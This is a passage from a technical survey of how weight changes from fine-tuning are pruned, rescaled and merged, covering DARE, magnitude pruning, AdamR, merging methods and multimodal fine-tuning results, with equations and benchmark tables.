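The factor 1/(1 − p) is right only when the surviving entries are a fair sample. Magnitude pruning, the usual alternative, keeps the largest entries. It did worse than DARE in most of the comparisons, especially at high drop rates, and rescaling made it much worse. With 70% of the delta gone, these were the scores of the 7-billion-weight models:

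| Test | Magnitude pruning | Magnitude pruning with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46.70 | 0.37 |
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 43.85 | 10.61 |
| HumanEval (code) | 21.34 | 3.05 |

In the four-weight example, the two largest entries, 0.4 and −0.3, make up 70% of the L1 length. Keeping only these two and doubling them gives (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), whose L1 length is 1.4 instead of 1.0. The overshoot is worse when a few large entries account for most of the delta and the drop rate is high.

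After magnitude pruning, a rescaling factor smaller than 1/(1 − p) can work better. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2025) compares three ways of treating the remaining weight changes on eight image tasks. The average score was 71.1 with the factor 1/(1 − p), 86.8 with no rescaling, and 90.8 when each weight matrix's delta was rescaled to its original L2 length. For the example above, the factor that restores the original length is only 1.10.

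These results fit a broader finding in *DisTaC* (2025), which multiplied the whole delta of image models by factors from 0 to 3 and found that accuracy held up better when the delta shrank than when it grew. Rescaling only the largest entries moves the model further along the delta's own direction. DARE also lengthens the delta, but mostly by adding a random error at right angles to it, so the model does not move further in that direction.

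DELLA, a successor to DARE, favours large entries by giving small ones a higher chance of being dropped. Even with unequal chances, dividing each surviving entry by its own probability of surviving preserves the expected value of every entry. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small language models, lists both DARE and DELLA among its merging techniques.

### Merging several fine-tuned models

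The main use that Yu and colleagues proposed for DARE was merging. If a developer has one model fine-tuned for mathematics and another for code, both starting from the same w0, the simplest way to combine them is task arithmetic, which adds the deltas:

w0 + λ(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

where λ scales the sum. The deltas can interfere. If one raises a weight by 0.001 and another lowers it by 0.001, the merged model has neither change. TIES, a more elaborate method, keeps only the largest entries of each delta, chooses for each weight the sign with the greater total, and averages the entries that have that sign. Yu and colleagues hoped to reduce interference by applying DARE to each delta first. At p = 0.9, two deltas both keep their entry for a given weight only 1% of the time.

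They merged three 13-billion-weight models, fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics and code. Here are two of the merges with TIES:

| Models merged | DARE | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and code | No | 63.6 | – | 0.0 |
| Instructions and code | Yes | 67.2 | – | 18.3 |
| All three | No | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| All three | Yes | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

In the first pair, TIES alone had left the merged model unable to write code, and DARE restored part of that ability. But the merged model still scored below both the instruction model (36.6 on HumanEval) and the code model (23.8). With all three models, DARE improved instruction following and coding but lowered the mathematics score by 4.6 points.

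The effects were smaller with task arithmetic, between −2.0 and +4.9 points on the five tests for the three-model merge. This fits the expectation argument, since task arithmetic only adds deltas, and the sum of the thinned deltas equals the original sum on average. Dropping entries makes collisions rarer, but at p = 0.9 the entries that collide are ten times as large. TIES, by contrast, selects entries by size and sign, so dropping some beforehand can change which ones it selects.

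On BERT and RoBERTa, DARE changed the average results of five merging methods by between −0.03% and +0.84%. Yu and colleagues picked the best of nine drop rates for each merge, and that choice alone could produce gains of this size. They also used DARE to merge models into a seven-billion-weight model that ranked first on a public leaderboard in January 2024. It averaged 75.49, compared with 75.29 for one of the models they merged, but they don't report a result for the same merge without DARE.

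Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) tested the interference claim more directly in *Altair-Nidhogg*. They used a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, and trained four specialists, including one that resists instructions hidden in the text. They measured each specialist's delta from a general fine-tuned version of the model, which serves as w0 here, and added the four deltas together.

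| Merge | General accuracy, change in points | Specialists' gains kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −9.0 | 42% |
| DARE, p = 0.9 | −9.5 | 38% |
| Dropping 90% without rescaling | +0.2 | 22% |
| Average of the four deltas | +1.7 | 52% |

Before the experiment, they recorded a prediction that DARE would recover at least three points of general accuracy, but it recovered none. Dropping entries without rescaling did repair the damage, as expected of an edit that shrinks the delta, but it lost most of the specialist skills. Averaging, which divides the sum by four, did better on both measures. The evidence comes from one small model and synthetic questions, and the share of gains kept by the plain sum is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 63%. Still, the pattern is close to what the calculation predicts.

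Larger language models give similar results. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight Llama and Gemma models separately for five kinds of task, merged the specialists, and measured how much of the original models' performance survived on unrelated tests such as general knowledge and translation. Merges with DARE kept 87.1% of that performance on average, compared with 88.3% for task arithmetic and 91.7% for TIES. DARE beat task arithmetic on four of the eight models and did worse on the other four, so it had no consistent effect on forgetting. TIES beat DARE on seven models and matched it on the eighth. The researchers tuned each method's settings separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random dropping.

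DARE also kept less of the specialists' performance, 83.1% compared with 87.2% for task arithmetic. Task arithmetic also did better than more elaborate merging methods in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025), which merged up to twelve public versions of each of four language models. Of the six methods tested, which included TIES but not DARE, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model, usually by less than 1%. DARE has other uses, for instance as a first step before adding a separate vector that restores safety behaviour.

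### A common formula for edits to a delta

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, explain DARE through the loss instead of the layer outputs. Let e be the change that an edit makes to w1, and g the gradient of the loss. For a small edit, the change in the loss is roughly

ΔL ≈ Σ gⱼeⱼ

For larger edits, Tang and colleagues average this sum over several points on the line from w1 to the edited weights.

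DARE changes a dropped entry by −δⱼ and a surviving one by +δⱼ × p/(1 − p). Let T be the sum of gⱼδⱼ over the whole delta. If the mask is random, the dropped entries account for about pT and the survivors for about (1 − p)T, so

ΔL ≈ [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − p)T − pT = 0

In DARE, enlarging the remaining entries cancels the effect of dropping the others. Magnitude pruning drops small entries without compensating for them, and Tang and colleagues found that it raised the loss on GSM8K at high drop rates.

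The formula also applies to stretching or shrinking a whole delta. Multiplying the delta by 1 + a changes the loss by about aT, so whether stretching or shrinking is better depends on the sign of T, which can differ between tasks. Shrinking the delta of Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked better than stretching it on most of eight tests, the exception being a test of following precise instructions.

To find out which kind of randomness matters, Tang and colleagues generalised DARE. They multiplied the chosen entries by a number k instead of setting them to zero, and multiplied the others by (1 − kp)/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. With k = 0.9, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.2 on GSM8K when they chose the entries at random and 76.0 when they chose all the negative delta entries. The score fell to 26.8 when they chose the entries for which gⱼδⱼ was negative.

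If that rule selected half of the entries, it multiplied one half of the delta by 0.9 and the other by 1.1. This moves the model away from w1 by a tenth of the delta's length, while DARE at p = 0.9 moves it by three times the delta's length. A small edit aligned with the gradient can therefore do more harm than a random edit thirty times as long.

However, the gradient at w1 is not enough to predict the effect of such edits. With k = 1.1, the same rule enlarges the entries whose growth should lower the loss and shrinks those whose growth should raise it. Based on the gradient at w1, this should be an improvement, but the score was 0.15, so the gradient must have changed a great deal between w1 and the edited weights.

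Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, points out that a first-order account of this kind cannot say when DARE will fail, and adds the next term of the approximation. The damage is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model with and without DARE, as a fraction of the divergence that the whole delta causes. The prediction is

damage ≈ p/[(1 − p)ρ]

where ρ compares the effect of the delta on the model's outputs with the average effect of the same entries with random signs. A high ρ means that the entries work together. In the earlier example of 10,000 equal contributions to one output, ρ is 10,000. In the four-weight parabola example, where each weight acts alone, ρ is 1, and the formula predicts that DARE at p = 0.5 will do 100% damage. It does. Each weight ends up either at its pretrained value or twice as far away as it should be, and both are equally far from its best value,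 so the whole improvement on the new task disappears.

Real deltas can have a much higher ρ. Shiromani measured a ρ of 474 for the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model. The damage was 0.2% at a drop rate of 0.5, 2.0% at 0.9 and 22% at 0.99, almost exactly as the formula predicted. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had a ρ of 18, the damage was 53% at a drop rate of 0.9.

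## Why drop-and-rescale fails when the weight change is large

DARE can drop 90% of one model's weight change with little harm, yet ruin another model by dropping 10%. Yu and colleagues made it fail on WizardCoder-Python-13B by measuring the model's delta from a different w0. Meta had made Code Llama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data, and WizardCoder's developers then fine-tuned Code Llama on programming instructions. The entries of WizardCoder's delta are usually within 0.0002 of zero when measured from Code Llama, but often larger than 0.01 when measured from Llama 2. With Llama 2 as w0, dropping just 10% of the delta reduced the model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 63.41 to 0.

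Huang, Cheng and Wang put a typical weight change at 0.0001, about 1% of the weight, so a change of 0.01 is about as large as the weight itself. Applying DARE to a delta with entries that large is much like applying it to the whole model, and doing that ruined WizardMath-13B at a drop rate of only 0.1. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works well when the delta's entries are small, for example within 0.002, and may fail otherwise.

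However, the two WizardCoder deltas differ in content as well as size. The larger one includes what the model learned from 500 billion tokens of code, which may be less redundant than the changes from a short round of instruction tuning.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in *DARE the Extreme*. MetaMath-llema-7B is a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 with two large datasets, and its delta entries have an average size of 0.017. In three other mathematics models derived from Llama 2, the average is between 0.0004 and 0.0007. MetaMath-llema scores 64.5 on the school mathematics test GSM8K before any pruning. These are its scores after four kinds of pruning:

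| Method | 10% dropped | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | 60% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random dropping without rescaling | 52.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Magnitude pruning | 63.0 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 32.0 |
| WANDA | 63.0 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 32.5 |

WANDA multiplies the size of each delta entry by the L2 length of the inputs it acts on and keeps the entries with the highest products. At a drop rate of 0.5, it preserved most of the model's score, while both random methods had already reduced the score to zero. Rescaling can't be the main cause of the failure here, because random dropping without it did only slightly better.

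### The error from a single random draw

Because a developer draws only one mask, the size of the error from a single draw matters more than the average over all masks.

Let cⱼ = δⱼxⱼ be the contribution of delta entry j to one output of a layer. The mask entry γⱼ is 1 if DARE keeps the entry and 0 if it drops it. The error in the output is then

error = Σ cⱼ[1 − γⱼ/(1 − p)]

The factor in brackets is 1 with probability p and −p/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. Its average is p − p = 0, and its variance is

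p × 1² + (1 − p) × [p/(1 − p)]² = p/(1 − p)

DARE drops entries independently of one another, so the variances add. If V is the sum of the squared contributions, Σcⱼ², the variance of the error is Vp/(1 − p), and the typical error is its square root.

Raising the drop rate p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases p/(1 − p) from 9 to 99, which makes the typical error about 3.3 times as large. In the earlier example of 10,000 equal contributions that add up to 1, the typical error rises from 0.03 to 0.10.

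Deng and colleagues prove a limit on the error from one draw. For drop rates above 0.5, with probability at least 1 − ε,

|error| ≤ √[2p/(1 − p)] × √[n(m² + s²)] × √ln(2/ε)

where n is the number of inputs, m is the mean of the contributions and s² is their variance across the inputs. In words, the possible error grows with the drop rate, with the average contribution and with how unequal the contributions are. The quantity n(m² + s²) is just V written another way. In the example with p = 0.9, the limit is 0.08 for 95% of draws.

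The limit concerns the absolute error. Multiplying every entry of a delta by 30 multiplies both the error and the total that DARE is meant to preserve by 30. The relative error stays the same, so it is not obvious why a larger delta should be more fragile.

This is probably because the error also disrupts what the pretrained weights do. By the earlier calculation, the error for a typical delta at p = 0.9 is only about 3% of the length of the weights, but for a delta as large as the weights, it is a third of their length even at p = 0.1. An error that large can damage any of the model's abilities, including writing coherent text.

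Shiromani predicts the damage from ρ, which measures how well the entries of a delta work together. Scaling every entry by the same factor doesn't change ρ, so DARE can fail even on a small delta if its ρ is low. The prediction relies on a quadratic approximation, and Shiromani found that the measured damage no longer matched it once the predicted damage passed about 100%. Deltas typical of supervised fine-tuning, with a ρ of about 6 or less, reach that point by a drop rate of 0.9.

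The three mathematics models with smaller deltas show that average delta size is only a rough guide to how much of its score a model keeps. Delta entries average 0.00073 in Abel-7B and 0.00072 in MetaMath-7B, but at a drop rate of 0.95, Abel-7B kept 64% of its GSM8K score and MetaMath-7B kept 89%. WizardMath-7B, whose entries average 0.00040, kept 86%. Size seems to matter when it differs by a factor of 20 or more, but it does not predict which of several models with similar-sized deltas will keep more of its score.

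Drop-and-rescale can do more damage when some delta entries contribute much more than others. In MetaMath-llema, Deng and colleagues identified six input dimensions with unusually large values and removed the delta entries acting on one dimension at a time. This lowered the GSM8K score from 64.5 to 48.0 for one dimension and by at most 3.5 points for each of the others. If a single entry provides half of an output, DARE at p = 0.9 deletes it nine times out of ten and otherwise multiplies it by ten, and neither result is close to the original output.

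Deng and colleagues found similar evidence in a two-layer network that they pretrained on photographs of objects and fine-tuned on pictures of house numbers. Normalisation layers keep the inputs to each layer on a similar scale. Without them, the network's accuracy began to fall at a lower drop rate.

### Rescaling by a smaller factor

Multiplying the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p) makes the average error zero but amplifies the random error. A smaller factor leaves the output too low on average but makes it less noisy. Deng and colleagues write the factor as 1/q, with q larger than 1 − p, and look for the best q by experiment.

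A calculation for one output illustrates the trade-off, although it is not the method they use. Let S be the sum of the contributions, Σcⱼ. With a rescaling factor of 1/q, the average output from the pruned delta is (1 − p)S/q, and the expected squared error is

[1 − (1 − p)/q]²S² + p(1 − p)V/q²

The first term comes from the average shortfall and the second from the randomness of the draw. Setting the derivative with respect to 1/q to zero gives

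S²[1 − (1 − p)/q] = pV/q

and therefore

q = (1 − p) + pV/S²

Suppose p = 0.99 and S²/V = 100. Then q = 0.01 + 0.0099, or about 0.02, so the best factor is about 50 instead of the standard 100. The standard factor gives an expected squared error of 99% of S², which is hardly better than discarding the whole delta, while the best factor gives about 50%.

For a single output, S²/V equals ρ. In the example of 10,000 equal contributions, ρ is 10,000 and the best q at p = 0.99 is 0.0101, almost exactly the standard value. The correction matters when ρ is not much larger than p/(1 − p).

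Deng and colleagues found that the best values of q for BERT, a small language model, were in this range at a drop rate of 0.99. The best q was about 0.018 on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, and about 0.033 on SST-2, a set of film reviews. In the formula for one output, these values correspond to S²/V ratios of about 120 and 43. A real network has thousands of outputs whose errors interact, so the agreement with the worked value of 0.02 shows only that the size of the trade-off is plausible.

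There are two ways to search for q. With labelled validation data, the developer picks the value that gives the best score. Without labels, the developer runs one batch of text through the pruned and unpruned models and picks the value that changes the last layer's outputs least. Both methods worked about equally well in most tests at a drop rate of 0.99:

| Model and test | Unpruned | DARE | Best q with labels | Best q without labels |
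|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | 56.2 | 4.3 | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 90.3 | 51.0 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 65.5 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.9 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| Abel-7B, GSM8K | 58.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 21.3 |

Random guessing scores 0 on CoLA and about 50 on SST-2, so standard DARE had erased nearly all of BERT's gains from fine-tuning. Tuning q recovered most of them. The mathematics models recovered only 35% to 65% of their original scores. They may have benefited less than a classifier that gives one label per text because a wrong step early in a solution can spoil the final answer.

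Adjusting the rescaling factor helps less at lower drop rates. With 95% of the delta dropped, MetaMath-7B scored 58.2 with the standard factor and 59.1 with the best q. Choosing a separate factor for each layer further raised BERT's CoLA score at a 99% drop rate, from 49.0 to 53.1, but did not consistently help the larger models.

Such high drop rates are meant to save storage. BERT's full delta takes 418 megabytes, which falls to 109 megabytes after dropping 90% of the entries and 11 megabytes after dropping 99%. A developer who serves many fine-tuned versions may accept a slightly lower score to save that space. Someone who needs only one model gains little from going beyond 90%.

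### Penalising the delta during training

The other repair from Deng and colleagues makes the delta easier to prune in the first place. AdamR is a version of the optimiser AdamW that replaces weight decay with a pull towards w0. If u is the result of the usual Adam step, the update is

w ← u − (ηλ/√v̄)(w − w0)

where λ sets the strength of the pull and v̄ is the average, over all the weights, of Adam's running estimate of the squared gradient. This is close to the separate-step form of L2-SP, except that the pull grows stronger when the gradients are small.

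| Model and test | Unpruned, ordinary training | Unpruned, AdamR | 99% dropped, ordinary training | 99% dropped, AdamR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | 56.24 | 59.27 | 4.25 | 57.24 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 90.25 | 89.91 | 51.00 | 88.17 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 62.10 | 59.27 | 7.65 | 59.01 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 92.09 | 92.89 | 51.81 | 91.95 |

After training with AdamR, both models lost at most about two points when DARE removed 99% of their deltas. Before pruning, the penalty lowered RoBERTa's CoLA score by 2.8 points and raised BERT's, but had little effect on most of the other scores. Deng and colleagues also tested a larger version of BERT on judging how similar two sentences are. It scored 86.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. When DARE dropped 99.9% of the delta, the model scored 86.3 if it had been trained with AdamR and 0 if it had not.

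The parabola calculation for L2-SP suggests why this works so well. A distance penalty most strongly shrinks the changes that do little to lower the loss, such as random drift. These changes add to V, and so to DARE's error, without adding much to the useful total. Shrinking every entry by the same factor would not improve the ratio of the error to the useful total.

AdamR borrows its penalty from methods that limit forgetting, but here it is used for compression, and the experiments measure only target performance. DARE at a drop rate of 0.99 makes the delta ten times as long, so unless AdamR has shortened the delta by more than a factor of ten, the pruned model ends up further from w0 than ordinary fine-tuning would have left it. A developer who wants to preserve old skills as well as save storage would have to test those skills after pruning.

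AdamR also doesn't help someone who has only the finished weights, who can still tune q or choose which entries to keep.

### Keeping the most important changes instead

Magnitude pruning did much better than DARE on MetaMath-llema, but it usually does worse when the weight changes are smaller. At a drop rate of 0.95, Deng and colleagues found that MetaMath-7B scored 58.2 on GSM8K with DARE, 23.6 with WANDA and 22.8 with magnitude pruning.

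An idealised delta whose entries follow a bell curve centred on zero shows how both results can occur. The table compares the length of each method's error with the length of the delta, and gives the share of the L1 length that magnitude pruning removes.

| Drop rate | Error length, DARE | Error length, magnitude pruning | L1 length removed by magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 2% | 1% |
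| 0.3 | 65% | 12% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 300% | 75% | 74% |

Magnitude pruning always makes a smaller error in the weights than DARE does. The size of the error matters most when the delta is as large as MetaMath-llema's, because DARE's error would overwhelm the pretrained weights. But the error from magnitude pruning is systematic. If all the entries push an output in the same direction, removing the smallest 90% of them reduces their combined effect by 74%. DARE preserves the combined effect on average, and the network can tolerate its random error if the delta is small.

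So importance-based pruning is the better choice when the delta is large, the drop rate is moderate and retraining is impossible. Deng and colleagues recommend WANDA in that case and DARE with a tuned q for smaller deltas. If retraining is possible, they prefer AdamR followed by DARE.

A developer who retrains can also use an L1 penalty, which prepares the delta for magnitude pruning by concentrating the change in fewer entries. With 99% of the delta pruned, the penalty raised RoBERTa's score on SST-2 from 68.0 to 91.9, about the same as with AdamR and DARE. On CoLA it raised the score from 0 to only 32.8, compared with 59.0 with the L2 penalty and DARE.

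The best pruning method might also depend on the type of network. In *CABS+*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared random and magnitude pruning before merging several models. Random pruning did better for RoBERTa, which reads a whole text at once (79.8 against 78.5), and magnitude pruning did better for GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it (78.1 against 77.0). They suggest that GPT-2's training concentrates the important changes in fewer weights.

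But their other results don't support this explanation. The RoBERTa figures come from merging four models and the GPT-2 figures from merging two. When Liu and colleagues merged six models of each type, the order reversed. GPT-2 scored 65.9 with random pruning and 54.3 with magnitude pruning, while RoBERTa scored 67.2 with random pruning and 68.3 with magnitude pruning. MetaMath-7B predicts one token at a time, as GPT-2 does, and random pruning worked far better for it. The size of the delta is therefore a better basis for choosing a method than the type of network.

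### Merging deltas of different lengths

A long delta can cause problems in a merge even without pruning. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, the image-and-caption model, separately on eight image tasks. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the same number of training steps made the deltas five to seven times as long. They then merged seven models trained at the lower rate with one trained at the higher rate, and repeated this until each task had been the one trained at the higher rate.

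| Merging method | All at the lower rate | One at the higher rate | One at the higher rate, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5 | 49.2 | 84.4 |

These are average accuracies over the eight tasks. The separate models averaged 89.9% when all of them used the lower rate and 89.3% when one used the higher rate, so the higher rate barely reduced their accuracy. WUDI-Merging, which computes the merged delta by optimisation, was the best of the three methods when the deltas had similar lengths and by far the worst when they did not.

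Yoshida and colleagues attribute the damage to the direction of the combined delta. Deltas from different tasks are usually close to perpendicular. If one of two perpendicular deltas is six times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the longer delta and only 0.16 with the shorter one. The merged model therefore moves almost entirely in the direction of the longer delta.

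This can't be the whole explanation, because the sum still contains all of the shorter delta. If outputs responded linearly to the weights, the shorter delta would have the same effect on its own task as before. The harm must come from the longer delta's effect on outputs for the other tasks' images, or from how the merging methods choose and scale entries. TIES, for example, favours the sign with the greater total at each weight, so a long delta sets the sign at most weights where the deltas disagree.

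The correction shrinks the longest delta to the average length of the other seven. This can lower the model's accuracy on its task, so the shrunken model is then trained briefly to match the original model's output probabilities on unlabelled images, with a penalty that keeps its weights from moving far. After 500 steps, the model performed about as well as the original, and its delta was about 1.1 times the target length.

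Shrinking the long delta is safer than stretching the short ones. In *DisTaC*, deltas stretched to three times their original length gave lower accuracy than the pretrained model on all eight tasks. Deltas of equal length can still merge badly. Training with label smoothing, which makes a model less confident in its answers, lowered the accuracy of task arithmetic to 51.0%, even though the separate models were as accurate as before.

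The learning rate also matters when all the models in a merge were fine-tuned with the same one. Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning settings and measured average accuracy after merging.

| Learning rate | Merged accuracy | Training epochs | Merged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 79.15 | 1 | 80.11 |
| 0.000005 | 80.22 | 3 | 81.30 |
| 0.00001 | 81.05 | 5 | 81.12 |
| 0.00002 | 81.30 | 10 | 80.45 |
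| 0.00005 | 80.67 | | |

Accuracy rises and then falls as the learning rate or the number of epochs (passes through the training data) increases. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score after one epoch to incomplete learning of the tasks, and the low score at the lowest learning rate to interference between tasks that changed too many of the same weights. They suggest that the models became too specialised at the highest learning rate and after ten epochs. Higher learning rates and more epochs usually produce longer deltas, but the researchers measured the overlap between the tasks' changes, not the length of the deltas. Overlap doesn't explain both accuracy curves. It fell steadily from 85% to 32% as the learning rate rose, but when the number of epochs was varied, it was highest when accuracy was highest.

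The curves are also shallow, varying by about two points across a 50-fold range of learning rates and about one point across the numbers of epochs. The table doesn't include the individual models' scores at each setting, so part of the rise may come from better individual models. By comparison, a tenfold difference in one CLIP model's learning rate lowered task arithmetic's score by almost seven points. The models and tasks differ, but a mismatch between deltas looks more harmful than a moderately poor shared setting.

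Merging can also leave the combined delta too short. Averaging several deltas shortens the part specific to each task, and TIES shortens them further by deleting small entries. *MAGIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects this layer by layer. One version sets the scale from the lengths of the original deltas and needs no examples from the tasks being merged. Another runs a few unlabelled examples through the models and compares how far each layer's output has moved from the pretrained model's. It then multiplies the merged model's movement by the average ratio needed to match the specialists.

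Increasing the delta by a tenth in some layers noticeably lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues rank the layers by this sensitivity on a general image dataset, then let the delta only shrink in the ten most sensitive layers and only grow in the others.

Li and colleagues merged the mathematics model WizardMath-7B with Llama 2's chat model and corrected the result using only the weights. The average score on GSM8K and AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, was 51.2, compared with 43.2 for plain task arithmetic and 42.1 for a merge using DARE. Both scores were higher than with plain task arithmetic. A larger scaling factor λ may have achieved some of this gain without a layer-by-layer correction. They give λ as 0.3 for task arithmetic, and if they used that value here too, each delta entered the merge at less than a third of its original length.

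Correcting a delta's length in the weights can also lower accuracy. For Iso-C, another method of merging the eight CLIP models, the weight-only correction lowered average accuracy from 83.1% to 82.3%, while the correction based on layer outputs raised it to 86.3%. The delta was too long when measured in the weights, but its effect on the outputs was too small. A weight change of a given length has more effect on a task's outputs when it lines up with the directions of that task's inputs, so a correction based only on the lengths of two deltas can shrink a delta that should be enlarged, or the reverse.

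## How the task gap affects the methods in multimodal models

The multimodal models discussed here take an image and text as input and generate text in reply. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A small network called the connector converts these into the form the language model uses for its tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. LLaVA, VILA and InstructBLIP all have this design.

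Developers usually freeze the vision encoder and fine-tune the connector and some or all of the language model. The fine-tuning dataset tends to be small, with one kind of question and one kind of answer, such as a one-sentence caption or the letter of a multiple-choice option, so it doesn't exercise the model's other skills, such as reading the text on a sign. *Model Tailor* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on captions from Flickr30k, a set of everyday photographs. The model's accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, fell from 50.0% to 27.2%.

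### Seven ways of fine-tuning on four tasks

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared their method, SPIDER, with ordinary fine-tuning and five other methods. The new tasks were captioning photographs (Flickr30k and COCO) and answering multiple-choice questions about abstract diagrams (IconQA) or school science (ScienceQA). The researchers trained the connector and the last two layers of the language model for five epochs, on 10,000 examples per task.

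Source performance is the average accuracy on OKVQA, TextVQA, OCRVQA and GQA, four sets of questions about images used in the models' earlier training. Target performance is accuracy for the question tasks and CIDEr for the captioning tasks. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches several human-written captions, and it can exceed 100.

The L2 penalty had a strength of 0.001. The baseline labelled "Grafting" was an L1 penalty with a strength of 0.000001, not a learned mask. Half Fine-Tuning trained a random half of the parameter blocks at each step. DARE and Model Tailor edited the finished weights. These are the results for VILA, a model with three billion weights, with source performance before the slash and target performance after it:

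| Method | Flickr30k | COCO | IconQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 61.4 / 55.4 | 61.4 / 107.6 | 61.4 / 19.9 | 61.4 / 69.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.0 / 66.7 | 48.2 / 102.1 | 41.4 / 87.1 | 52.2 / 75.8 |
| L2 penalty | 39.3 / 62.8 | 44.6 / 99.8 | 30.0 / 86.4 | 48.5 / 76.4 |
| L1 penalty | 40.6 / 63.7 | 43.6 / 99.8 | 33.1 / 87.2 | 51.2 / 76.0 |
| Half Fine-Tuning | 51.7 / 70.2 | 50.2 / 106.2 | 50.1 / 88.2 | 56.2 / 76.8 |
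| DARE | 45.4 / 65.7 | 47.0 / 100.7 | 42.5 / 88.1 | 52.7 / 77.5 |
| Model Tailor | 47.0 / 65.0 | 47.0 / 102.4 | 43.8 / 88.2 | 52.5 / 76.0 |
| SPIDER | 55.4 / 83.5 | 55.9 / 122.7 | 55.3 / 84.1 | 59.3 / 76.0 |

The methods' ranking on source performance hardly depends on the task. SPIDER preserved the most on all four tasks, Half Fine-Tuning came next, and the two penalties preserved the least. DARE, Model Tailor and ordinary fine-tuning were always within 2.4 points of one another.

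The ranking on target performance depends on the task. SPIDER led by 13 and 17 points on the two captioning tasks but came last on IconQA. On ScienceQA, all seven methods were within 1.7 points. The ranking also depends on the model. When Huang and colleagues repeated the captioning tests on LLaVA, which has seven billion weights, Half Fine-Tuning came second on Flickr30k but last on COCO. On COCO, it scored 46.2 for source and 79.9 for target, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 48.8 and 92.0.

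Part of SPIDER's lead on captions probably comes from avoiding overfitting. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO captions made both models worse at that same task, lowering LLaVA's score from 110.5 to 92.0. When Huang and colleagues doubled the number of epochs on Flickr30k, VILA's target score fell from 66.7 to 65.6 and its source score from 47.0 to 44.1. *Be Confident* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on several tasks at once often harms tasks with free-form answers, and suggests that such answers depend mainly on the model's language patterns. A method that keeps weights close to their pretrained values could therefore improve captions even if it chose poorly which weights to change. On IconQA, where an answer is a single letter, the same restraint lowered SPIDER's score by three points.

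### Why the penalties did so badly

Both penalties caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning on every task, the opposite of L2-SP's effect on image classifiers. If training reaches the minimum of the penalised loss, the delta can't be longer than it would be without the penalty. So either a shorter delta caused more forgetting here, or the penalised training did not work as intended. Huang and colleagues report only one strength for each penalty and no delta lengths, so either is possible.

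An L1 penalty of the same strength worked far better in text-only models. When Huang, Cheng and Wang added it to the RTE run, Llama3-8B's average score on the four general tests fell from 0.62 to 0.56, compared with 0.14 without the penalty. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate for VILA. The VILA results are therefore weak evidence against distance penalties in general.

Some entries in the SPIDER comparison also look like copying errors. For five methods, the TextVQA score after training on Flickr30k is identical to two decimal places to the score after training on IconQA. The repeated values fit the other IconQA results better, which suggests that the Flickr30k entries are wrong. Without TextVQA, the L2 penalty still trails ordinary fine-tuning by 3.9 points on Flickr30k, but DARE trails by only 0.4 instead of 1.7. After training on COCO, ordinary fine-tuning and SPIDER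 have the same GQA score, 56.63, while every other method scores below 54. Leaving out GQA removes the small advantage of ordinary fine-tuning over DARE and Model Tailor. The large differences remain when these scores are left out, but differences of one or two points do not mean much.

### Model Tailor: keeping a tenth of the change and adjusting it

Model Tailor keeps about 10% of the fine-tuned weights and adjusts them to make up for the changes it discards.

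To choose the 10%, it gives each delta entry δₘ two scores. One is the size of the entry, |δₘ|. The other estimates how much the new task's loss would rise if the entry went back to zero and the remaining entries adjusted as well as they could:

δₘ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₘₘ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures, which the method estimates one layer at a time from a few examples of the new task. Zhu and colleagues rescale both scores to the range from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. For each entry that it removes, the method then changes the others by

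−(δₘ/[H⁻¹]ₘₘ) × (column m of H⁻¹)

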